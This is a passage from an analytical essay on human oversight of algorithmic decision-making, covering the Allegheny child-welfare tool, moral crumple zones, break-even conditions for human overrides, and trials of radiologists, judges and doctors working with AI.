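Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have defended their child-welfare software in much the same way. When the tool was less than a year old, they stressed that it would assist human decisions rather than replace them (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2017). The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as designed to "support, not replace, professional judgment". Green quotes the county as writing that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions", and that the tool has few if any unintended bad effects because workers are willing to use their discretion.

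The county has also argued that the tool is better than its staff's unaided decisions. In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), officials agreed with their ethics reviewers that, because the tool is more accurate, not using it would raise significant ethical issues. Green objects that governments contradict themselves when they promote an algorithm as better than people and then cite human oversight as the safeguard against it.

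The two claims are compatible. A tool can be more accurate on average and still make mistakes that a well-informed person would spot, and the county's screeners resisted many of the wrong scores caused by a software fault. They also had reasonable working conditions. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process.

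Allegheny is therefore a poor example of Green's first flaw. It fits the second better, because the county relied on its screeners' discretion before anyone had shown that screeners could catch the tool's errors. That evidence came years later, and only because the software had malfunctioned.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person operating it can absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

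One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots raised the nose so far that the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, which made the right action seem wrong. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts on that model, though not yet on this plane, but reports gave this less prominence.

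Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign of a fault except their patients' pain, and that months of investigation came before the publicity. Operators seem more likely to be blamed unfairly when an accident is sudden and public and they appear to have been able to prevent it. Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

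A human oversight mandate can put someone in this position, since it names a person whose job is to prevent the system's errors. Green gives the example of Detroit police wrongly arresting a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief complained of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, which means investigators would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

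People in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong, as the operator in the Tempe crash had. Green would not excuse operators completely, but would judge them less harshly if their employer gave them a task people could not reasonably be expected to do.

### Green's alternative: prove it first, then ask permission

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which makes an agency's leaders justify an algorithm before anyone uses it. He does not want agencies simply to remove the reviewer and let algorithms decide.

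The agency first has to show in writing that an algorithm should be used in the decision. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much the decision requires individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests, and its code and training data must be open to inspection, so COMPAS would not qualify.

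| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people decide; the algorithm helps if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | Mostly or only people decide; the algorithm helps if research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests quick experiments with laypeople to find obvious problems, then experiments with the professionals who would use the algorithm. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how the professionals use the algorithm, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

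The agency then publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use and to get the city council's approval after a public meeting.

In the benefits example, a trial would have shown that reviewers caught a fifth of the errors instead of half, and the agency could not have justified buying the software.

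### Who would judge the evidence, and what would waiting cost?

City councillors are unlikely to understand a risk model better than Wisconsin's justices did, and the agency that wants the software would write the report. Even a careful agency can get the numbers wrong. Allegheny County originally overstated its tool's accuracy because of a technical error in how the researchers had split their data. The corrected area under the curve was 70%, meaning that if one compares a child whom a court later removed from home with a child whom it did not, the tool scores the first child higher about 70% of the time. A coin toss would get 50%. Few councils could have found the original mistake, so elected bodies would need independent experts, but Green says little about who would appoint or pay them.

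Evaluation is also expensive. Allegheny County spent about $1.19 million developing and evaluating its tool, according to its Department of Human Services, and about a third of that went to two outside evaluations. The county published the full impact evaluation in April 2019, more than two and a half years after launch.

Waiting can also harm people. Researchers found that, before the tool was introduced, Allegheny staff declined to investigate one in four of the children the model would have flagged as highest risk. Nine in ten of those uninvestigated children were reported again within two years. A second report does not prove abuse, but some of these children probably needed help sooner.

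An agency might weigh the two dangers as follows, using the benefits example. If reviewers would catch half of the software's errors, a year spent testing leads to 100 more wrongful refusals (600 instead of 500). If they would catch only a fifth, a year without testing leads to 200 more (800 instead of 600). Let *p* be the probability that the reviewers are as good as the agency hopes. Skipping the test is better over that year only if 100*p* > 200(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two-thirds. The trials of human reviewers so far hardly justify that much confidence. The threshold should probably be higher still, because agencies tend to keep software for longer than a year.

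### Can better oversight answer the objection?

One reply is that an employer can design oversight well and test it, for example by planting errors. Green agrees that some improvement is likely but, like Bainbridge, doubts that people can reliably check a machine that outperforms them. In the university news item *Green*, Hindi (2025) quotes Green asking why people who are not very good at making predictions would be good at evaluating them.

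Reviewers can catch false inputs and missing facts without being better forecasters than the machine. A loan clerk may be unable to predict who will repay but still see that the software has missed three payslips. The Allegheny screeners could do much the same with the county's records. Green's doubt is much stronger when the inputs are correct and the reviewer is supposed to sense that the prediction is wrong.

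Laux's reply, institutionalised distrust, assumes that reviewers are fallible. It borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through measures such as regular elections and independent courts. Laux proposes rotating overseers, having them decide in groups and publishing their test results. Laux also wants agencies to justify the arrangement with evidence that the overseers are competent. Each institution's powers would be limited so that others can check it, and affected people could appeal and hold overseers to account.

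Laux also distinguishes overseers who influence the original decision, such as a loan clerk, from those who correct it later, such as an auditor or an appeals board. The second group can check the first.

These safeguards can conflict. Rotating auditors keeps them from depending on one client, but it also removes people who have learned how a system works. The accuracy of group decisions depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose three reviewers each catch 40% of errors independently. If two of them must object before a decision changes, together they catch only 35%, fewer than one reviewer alone. If a single objection is enough, they catch 78%. But if each also objects to 5% of correct decisions, the single-objection rule overturns 14% of correct decisions.

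Laux's proposal addresses the first flaw Green identifies better than the second. It could make reviewers more reliable, and its demand for evidence comes directly from Green. But Green warns that even perfect reviewers cannot fix an algorithm whose purpose is unjust, such as one that expands surveillance. Better oversight would make such a system harder to oppose.

A third reply is that removing reviewers could leave people worse off. Without its screeners, Allegheny County would have acted directly on the faulty scores. This reply is stronger against an agency that cites Green's findings to cut staff than against Green, who wants stronger justification rather than fewer reviewers. It also depends on the law, because removing a careless clerk can give the applicant a right to contest the decision, as Elena's loan refusal showed.

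### Which parts of the objection survive

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably is too broad. The Allegheny screeners caught many errors, and reliability warnings helped doctors in a 2026 trial. But later research supports the weaker claim that an agency should assume oversight does not work until it has evidence that it does. For example, most physicians in the 2026 heart-sound trial did not report that the AI was failing.

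European law still does not require that evidence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A clerk with 90 seconds for each file can be fully aware of the bias and still have no time to resist it.

Evidence that oversight works may also go out of date as AI takes over the tasks that keep overseers in practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) stresses this danger. If an agency tested staff who had learned the job without an algorithm's score, and then replaced them with staff who had always worked with one, it would need to test again.

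The claim that human oversight legitimizes flawed algorithms also holds up, although nobody has measured how many bad systems agencies adopt because a person will check them. The US exemption for some medical software is the clearest current example.

Lawmakers can require a human reviewer and still hold the organisation, rather than the reviewer, responsible for whether the review works. In 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber, not its reviewers, over drivers' accounts, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act likewise places responsibility on a company.

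## What human overrides cost in accuracy

An organisation that is responsible for its reviewers needs to know whether they improve its decisions, because they overturn some of a machine's correct outputs as well as correcting some of its errors. If the machine is already accurate, the harm from even a low rate of mistaken overrides can outweigh the benefit of the corrections.

### The break-even point

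For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine the effect of overrides:

- *e*, the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong;
- *h*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides; and
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides.

With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always makes it right, and overriding a correct output always makes it wrong. The reviewer therefore changes the accuracy of the decisions by

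*e*·*h* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

Overriding helps only if this is above zero, which means that

*f* < *h*·*e*/(1 − *e*)

Human overrides improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. If a machine makes 1,000 decisions and 10% are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects 50, and so must overturn fewer than 50 of the 900 correct outputs, or 5.6%. If only 2% are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 10 errors and must overturn fewer than 10 of the 980 correct outputs, or 1.0%.

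| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Limit on *f* if *h* is 50% | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to override a wrong output than a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | more than 4 |
| 10% | 5.6% | more than 9 |
| 2% | 1.0% | more than 49 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | more than 999 |

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. A more accurate machine makes this harder to achieve, even if the reviewer's judgment stays the same. For example, a clerk might override every output that looks odd, when 50% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones look odd. If the machine's error rate is 10%, the clerk overrides 95 of every 1,000 outputs and is right about 50 of them, which removes five errors overall. If the error rate is 2%, the clerk overrides 59 and is right about only 10, which adds 39 errors.

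A better machine's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower *h*. But reviewers may learn to trust the machine and override it less, which would lower *f*. Either way, a reviewer who overturns 1% of correct outputs can reduce accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### When some errors cost more than others

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan. If the error a reviewer corrects is *k* times as bad as the error they might introduce, the limit becomes *k*·*h*·*e*/(1 − *e*).

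The value of *k* depends on the direction of the override. Suppose a missed disease does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, 2% of the software's "healthy" results and 2% of its "diseased" results are wrong, and the doctor catches half of these errors. Overriding "healthy" results then does more good than harm if the doctor raises a false alarm for fewer than about 20% of the patients the software correctly cleared. Overriding "diseased" results is worthwhile only if the doctor wrongly clears fewer than 0.05% of the patients the software correctly flagged.

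An organisation could therefore let reviewers override freely in one direction and restrict them in the other. The American state laws that let software approve insurance claims but not deny them on medical grounds work similarly. Somebody still has to choose *k*, and people will disagree about it. A defendant in jail and a possible future victim of crime would weigh a mistaken release very differently.

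### Why radiologists gained nothing from better advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays either alone or with an AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

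The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. Yet radiologists who saw the AI's estimates were no more accurate on average than those who did not, even though seeing them shrank the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

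The AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The average combines these opposite effects.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. One is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, the reverse of automation bias. Ideal reasoning would give both a weight of 1, but in the model that best fits the data, radiologists gave their own judgment a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. When the AI's evidence should have multiplied the odds of disease by four, they multiplied them by about 1.4 (4 to the power of 0.26). This mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit of the advice, because even a small adjustment in the right direction makes an estimate more accurate.

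The other mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although the AI had looked at the same X-ray. If a disease affects 10% of patients and an AI estimates a 30% chance of it, that estimate taken alone is a reason for more suspicion. But a radiologist who has already seen a worrying shadow should expect an AI looking at the same shadow to give a higher figure, so 30% may be a reason for *less* suspicion. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that radiologists who made this mistake would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those assessments the AI's help did make them less accurate.

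People can give a machine too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong, so this does not contradict the experiment in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

The AI was an academic image classifier from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to generative AI. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of its output but had not worked with it for long. Longer training might help, although cash bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

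### Judges who override risk scores

In a large mid-Atlantic US city, judges receive a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain them before trial. The law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

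It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge may also override the algorithm because they generally prefer to release more people, and such an override is not evidence of how well the judge predicts who will cause trouble.

To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, they could use the cases of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score, including defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained.

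Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

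These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions for the defendant. Judges who heard more evidence might do better. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since they partly reflect where the police look.

### Doctors who compare notes with an AI

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to work alongside them. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each proposed diagnosis.

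| Who diagnosed the cases | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors who gave their own answer, then saw the AI's | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% in the paper's abstract, 87% in its detailed results |

The AI helped the doctors. Among those who answered before seeing its analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

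Whether the doctors helped or hindered the AI is much less clear. The AI alone scored highest, but its lead over the doctors who used it was not statistically significant. In an earlier trial with the same cases, an ordinary version of the AI did not significantly improve doctors' scores, though it did very well alone. Everett and colleagues attribute the better result to the structured comparison. They consider their findings preliminary because doctors with real patients do not receive a tidy written summary of each case.

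### The case for taking doctors out of the loop

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. The article argues that AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. It contends that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who override it will probably make care worse. It predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some of these tasks by 2030.

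In an interview reported by Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel argued that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's correction is more likely to introduce a new error than to catch an existing one. The break-even formula supports this for most doctors. To improve on an AI that accurate, a doctor who catches half of its errors must wrongly overturn fewer than one in 2,000 of its correct answers.

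*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes evidence that AI outperforms doctors at diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which would have widened the gap. Newer models have since overtaken o3, which would also widen the gap between AI and doctors.

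The evidence that doctors make AI *worse* is weaker. The article relies partly on a 2024 meta-analysis in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. Adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, and reduced accuracy when the AI was better. However, the experiments predate the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024, and most were not about medicine. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. That could also mean the teams and the AI performed about equally well, as they may have in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

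Most of the studies used simulated patients. According to Southwick, the cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven" in real practice. Emanuel agrees that real trials are needed and blames their scarcity on the lack of rules for approving autonomous AI, paying for it and assigning liability. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the article, also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal runs a virtual primary care company, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI.

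The American Medical Association rejected the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). In the same week the association released *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*, a framework that lists five lasting responsibilities of doctors, including preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment and overseeing the use of technology.

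This reply mostly concerns what doctors are for, while the JAMA article is about who is more accurate at particular tasks, so both could be right. A patient might get the best diagnosis from an AI and still need a doctor to explain it, examine them and help them choose a treatment. Robert Wachter, a doctor whose book the article criticises, takes roughly this position in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). He accepts that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks the article neglects everything else that doctors do and that patients value. None of this shows that a doctor's veto makes diagnoses more accurate, which would take evidence about the overrides themselves.

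### Where people do add accuracy

People can improve on a more accurate machine if they have information it lacks. The chest X-ray AI had only the image. A cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood, but a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, so a radiologist who has read the patient's history can sometimes make a diagnosis that the image alone can't settle. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had a similar advantage because they had heard the calls. Radiologists could lose their advantage if AI systems could also read clinical histories, though Agarwal and colleagues explain that privacy law and practical difficulties make these histories hard to collect for training.

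A person can also help by making different mistakes from the machine, even if they make more. The loan clerk who spots missing payslips is one example. According to Medical Economics, a few recent studies still found doctors as good as AI or better, for example at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and cases with unusual features. Doctors may add the most in cases like these.

The best evidence for dividing the work well between humans and AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists in this arm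 could also see what the AI had marked as suspicious.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, although that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Unlike most research on the subject, this trial involved real patients and followed them long enough to count missed cancers. It shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it. But it had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists with AI are more or less accurate than the AI alone.

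### Alternatives to a free override

An organisation can choose which outputs a person may change. Under **selective deferral**, the software decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a person.

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. It is confident about 800 of the decisions and gets 8 of those wrong. It is uncertain about the other 200 and gets 42 of those wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors in each group and overturns 5% of the correct decisions.

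| Arrangement | Software's errors that remain | New errors by the reviewer | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer can override any output | 25 | 48 | 73 |
| Reviewer can override only uncertain outputs | 29 | 8 | 37 |

The same reviewer lowers accuracy when free to override any decision but raises it when limited to cases where the system is uncertain, because the system makes enough errors in those cases for overrides to be worthwhile.

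Agarwal and colleagues go further and recommend that radiologists usually judge the cases the AI defers to them without seeing its estimate, since an uncertain estimate made them less accurate. They calculated the best division of labour for one type of lung abnormality. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If it costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without the AI's help. Compared with having radiologists read every X-ray unaided, this would reduce errors and save about $4.90 of the $10 that each reading costs.

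Selective deferral depends on the software flagging the cases it might get wrong. In the example, nobody checks the eight high-confidence errors, and the software may assign very high confidence to a decision based on a misread payslip. Occasional checks on a random sample of high-confidence decisions would help measure how common such errors are. The person also sees only difficult cases, which could change how they judge them. In Europe, a lender would need a legal exception for the refusals it leaves to the software.

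A second reviewer can filter out bad overrides. If software is wrong 2% of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct outputs, then in 1,000 decisions the reviewer corrects 10 errors and introduces 49. If a second, equally good reviewer has to agree before an override takes effect, and the two judge independently, they correct 5 errors and introduce two or three. This leaves slightly fewer errors than the software would make alone, but 15 of the software's 20 errors remain.

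Real reviewers are rarely fully independent. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, court officers could also recommend overriding the algorithm, but only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases. Nearly all of their recommendations were for detention, so requiring approval evidently did not balance overrides toward detention with overrides toward release.

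An AI acting as the second reader may not be independent either. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A second reader, human or machine, should therefore answer before seeing the first reader's answer.

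An organisation could instead accept an override only with a stated reason, such as a fact that the software lacked or misread. This rule should stop overrides based on a vague feeling, while still letting a clerk who has found three missing payslips override the software. It may also deter some good overrides, as Sterz and colleagues warned, and reviewers can invent a plausible reason afterwards. The studies of radiologists, judges and doctors described here did not test such a rule, so its effect on accuracy is a reasonable guess.

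Recording the reasons for overrides would at least show which kinds work. For example, the less skilled judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and a court could discover from its records that overrides on this ground tend to fail. It would be harder to identify the skilled judges and let only them override. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues found the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to tell reliably who was skilled.

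## Reasons to keep human control despite the cost

Suppose an organisation has measured its reviewers and found that their overrides make its decisions less accurate on average. It may still have good reasons to keep people in control, but those reasons call for different kinds of control. People could have:

- a **veto**, so that someone can change any decision before it takes effect;
- an **appeal**, in which someone reconsiders a decision if the person affected asks;
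- **sampling**, in which staff check a random selection of decisions; or
- **power over the system**, so that someone can change, pause or withdraw it.

The veto costs the most accuracy, because it allows a mistaken override in every case.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a regulator might want a person in the loop. The person may correct errors, act as a backup in an emergency, justify decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, take responsibility, or slow things down. A person may also be there to show that somebody has acted on a risk, to preserve a job, or to help users deal with the system.

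A clerk who reviews loan refusals would need something different for each of the main roles:

| Role | What the clerk needs |
|---|---|
| Correct errors | The applicant's file and the authority to change the decision |
| Justify decisions | Insight into how the software reached them, but no veto |
| Protect dignity | Time to hear the applicant |
| Take responsibility | Enough power, information and time to deserve the blame |
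| Slow things down | A limit on how many decisions can go out each day |

A design that suits one role of human oversight can undermine another. If clerks see only the cases the software is unsure about, they may correct more errors than they introduce, but nobody will have reviewed the applications that the software refuses with high confidence. If the bank makes clerks personally liable for bad loans, it has someone to hold responsible, but the clerks may refuse every doubtful applicant to protect themselves. A rule that slows down approvals is useless in an emergency if it also slows down the person trying to stop the system.

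Crootof and colleagues warn that people often defend jobs by claiming that workers are needed to catch errors. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians wanted doctors to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. They may be right, but they have an interest in keeping that authority. If the aim is to catch errors, a regulator could require better software instead.

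### Rare failures that hit many cases at once

A faulty update can make software wrong about thousands of people at once, whereas a tired clerk makes mistakes one at a time. An average from ordinary years does not include such a software failure.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a year, and human overrides add 150 errors a year overall. About once in 20 years, the system fails badly and makes 6,000 errors, of which reviewers would catch half. Overrides then prevent 3,000 errors every 20 years, or 150 a year on average, which equals the number they add. A small change in either estimate would therefore determine whether overrides reduce or increase errors.

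| One failure every | Share of errors caught | Errors prevented per year | Net effect of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 300 | 150 fewer errors a year |
| 20 years | 50% | 150 | None |
| 40 years | 50% | 75 | 75 more errors a year |
| 20 years | 20% | 60 | 90 more errors a year |

Planting errors can help an organisation estimate the catch rate, but it can learn little from experience about how often a rare failure happens. A system that fails on average once in ten years has a 59% chance of running for five years without a failure (0.9⁵), and one that fails once in 40 years has an 88% chance. Five years without a failure are therefore weak evidence about which system the organisation has, although the veto is worth four times as much with the first as with the second.

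An organisation could also reasonably treat 6,000 errors in one year as worse than 6,000 spread over decades, because they would overwhelm its appeals staff and leave many people without income at once. That would favour the veto in a close case.

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. The system sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of the accused did not check, and began taking wages and tax refunds from those who did not answer. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so review may not account for the whole gap. The state later reversed 44,000 cases, refunded $21 million, and agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

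Reviewers seem to have helped in Michigan, but a 44% rate of false accusations is still disastrous. An auditor who checked 50 automated accusations at random would have expected to find about 46 false, which would have been enough reason to switch the software off.

Sampling does better in the imagined case too. Suppose the 6,000 errors occur evenly over 50 working weeks, so that 120 of each week's 200 decisions are wrong. An employee who checks ten random decisions a week and notices only half of the errors would find about three in the first week. If managers pause the system after two weeks, it will have made 240 errors instead of 6,000. That prevents an average of 288 errors a year, almost twice as many as the veto, without the 150 errors that the veto adds.

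Sampling comes too late if the system makes all 6,000 errors overnight, so an organisation should hold back unusually large batches until someone has checked part of them. Checking ten cases a week would also probably miss a fault that affects one applicant in 200. Still, the danger of rare failures is mostly a reason for sampling and the power to pause the system. It justifies giving a person a veto over every decision only where a mistake does immediate and irreversible harm and the person has time to prevent it.

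### Aims that the target leaves out

The 150 added errors are counted by the organisation's own measure, which may be incomplete. Loan software might predict only whether people will repay, while the bank also wants to avoid loans that someone could repay only by leaving the heating off all winter. If a clerk refuses such a loan, an audit based on repayment will count the refusal as a mistake. The same problem arises in court. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that accuracy may not be a judicial system's only goal, or its most important one.

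Anyone can use this argument to defend a bad override by appealing to an aim that nobody measured. The less skilled judges in the bail study also relied on factors that the algorithm did not use, and did worse as a result. An organisation should therefore name the unmeasured aim in advance and check whether overrides serve it.

If the aim applies to everybody, as in the heating example, it is better to give people power over the system than over individual decisions. Changing what the software predicts, or adding a rule about affordability, corrects every decision at once, including those of clerks who would never have thought about heating. A person needs to decide individual cases only when nobody can write the aim down beforehand because its weight depends on the circumstances.

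### Individual justice

Some circumstances are too unusual for rule-makers to anticipate. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is sensible for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a transfusion.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the underlying ideal *individual justice*, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A system that learns from past cases can't do this, however accurate it becomes, because it works by generalising from them. Binns concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

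This argument supports a human role in every case most directly, because nobody knows beforehand whose circumstances are exceptional. Binns also recognises that it conflicts with consistency. Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the conflict can be severe. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which had worked like a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew.

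Binns also worries that people may have unequal access to human judgment. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' exemption from automated treatment, such as human review of online posts for a select few. A bank that gave its wealthiest customers a personal hearing and left everyone else to the software would distribute individual justice very unfairly.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people and machines differ as much as the argument requires, because software can take in facts about an individual and people constantly generalise. Huq does see a difference between predicting what someone will do and blaming them for what they did, and explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's owner is out, but believes the screen is blue because the screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend walks past and sees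 that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed and the owner would not, so only the friend's belief passes the kind of counterfactual test that the Delft philosophers took from Nozick.

An accusation of fraud based only on how similar people behave is like the owner's belief, because an honest claimant could have done nothing to avoid it. Huq adds that penalties imposed on such grounds do not deter anyone. But Huq does not think this justifies a general right to a human decision, since governments mostly use machine learning for predictions. The argument does suggest that individual justice matters most when the outcome is an accusation or a punishment, or when the law deliberately leaves room for moral judgment, so a person should decide those cases. For an ordinary loan, an appeal seems enough.

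### Is there a right to a human decision?

If people had a right to a human decision, the accuracy lost by having a human decide would matter much less, because rights usually hold even when they are inconvenient. Huq examines the possible foundations for such a right and rejects them all.

**Dignity.** Many people feel treated as objects when a machine makes a decision about them. Huq replies that a hearing can be humiliating too, since a powerful stranger examines a person's failings and may simply dislike them. Users of an automated therapist called Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the argument from dignity, in which a human decision is inherently more respectful, from a weaker one, in which the human must do something useful, such as listening. Huq's examples count against the strong version, but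 much less against the weaker one, which an appeal could satisfy.

Huq gives more weight to the claim that people need a chance to supply facts the machine lacks. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and a conscientious official corrected the mistake. Huq says a right to such help could be "undue process", because giving everyone a reviewer would introduce more errors than it removed.

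Huq worries even about a right limited to appeals. Wealth and education may be better predictors than merit of who appeals. Undeserving applicants, whom Huq calls the "Elizabeth Taylors", will also appeal, and some will win, which may leave less for people in need. Where the law lists exactly which facts count, new reasons can't change the result. Huq would rather improve the data and audit the system, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

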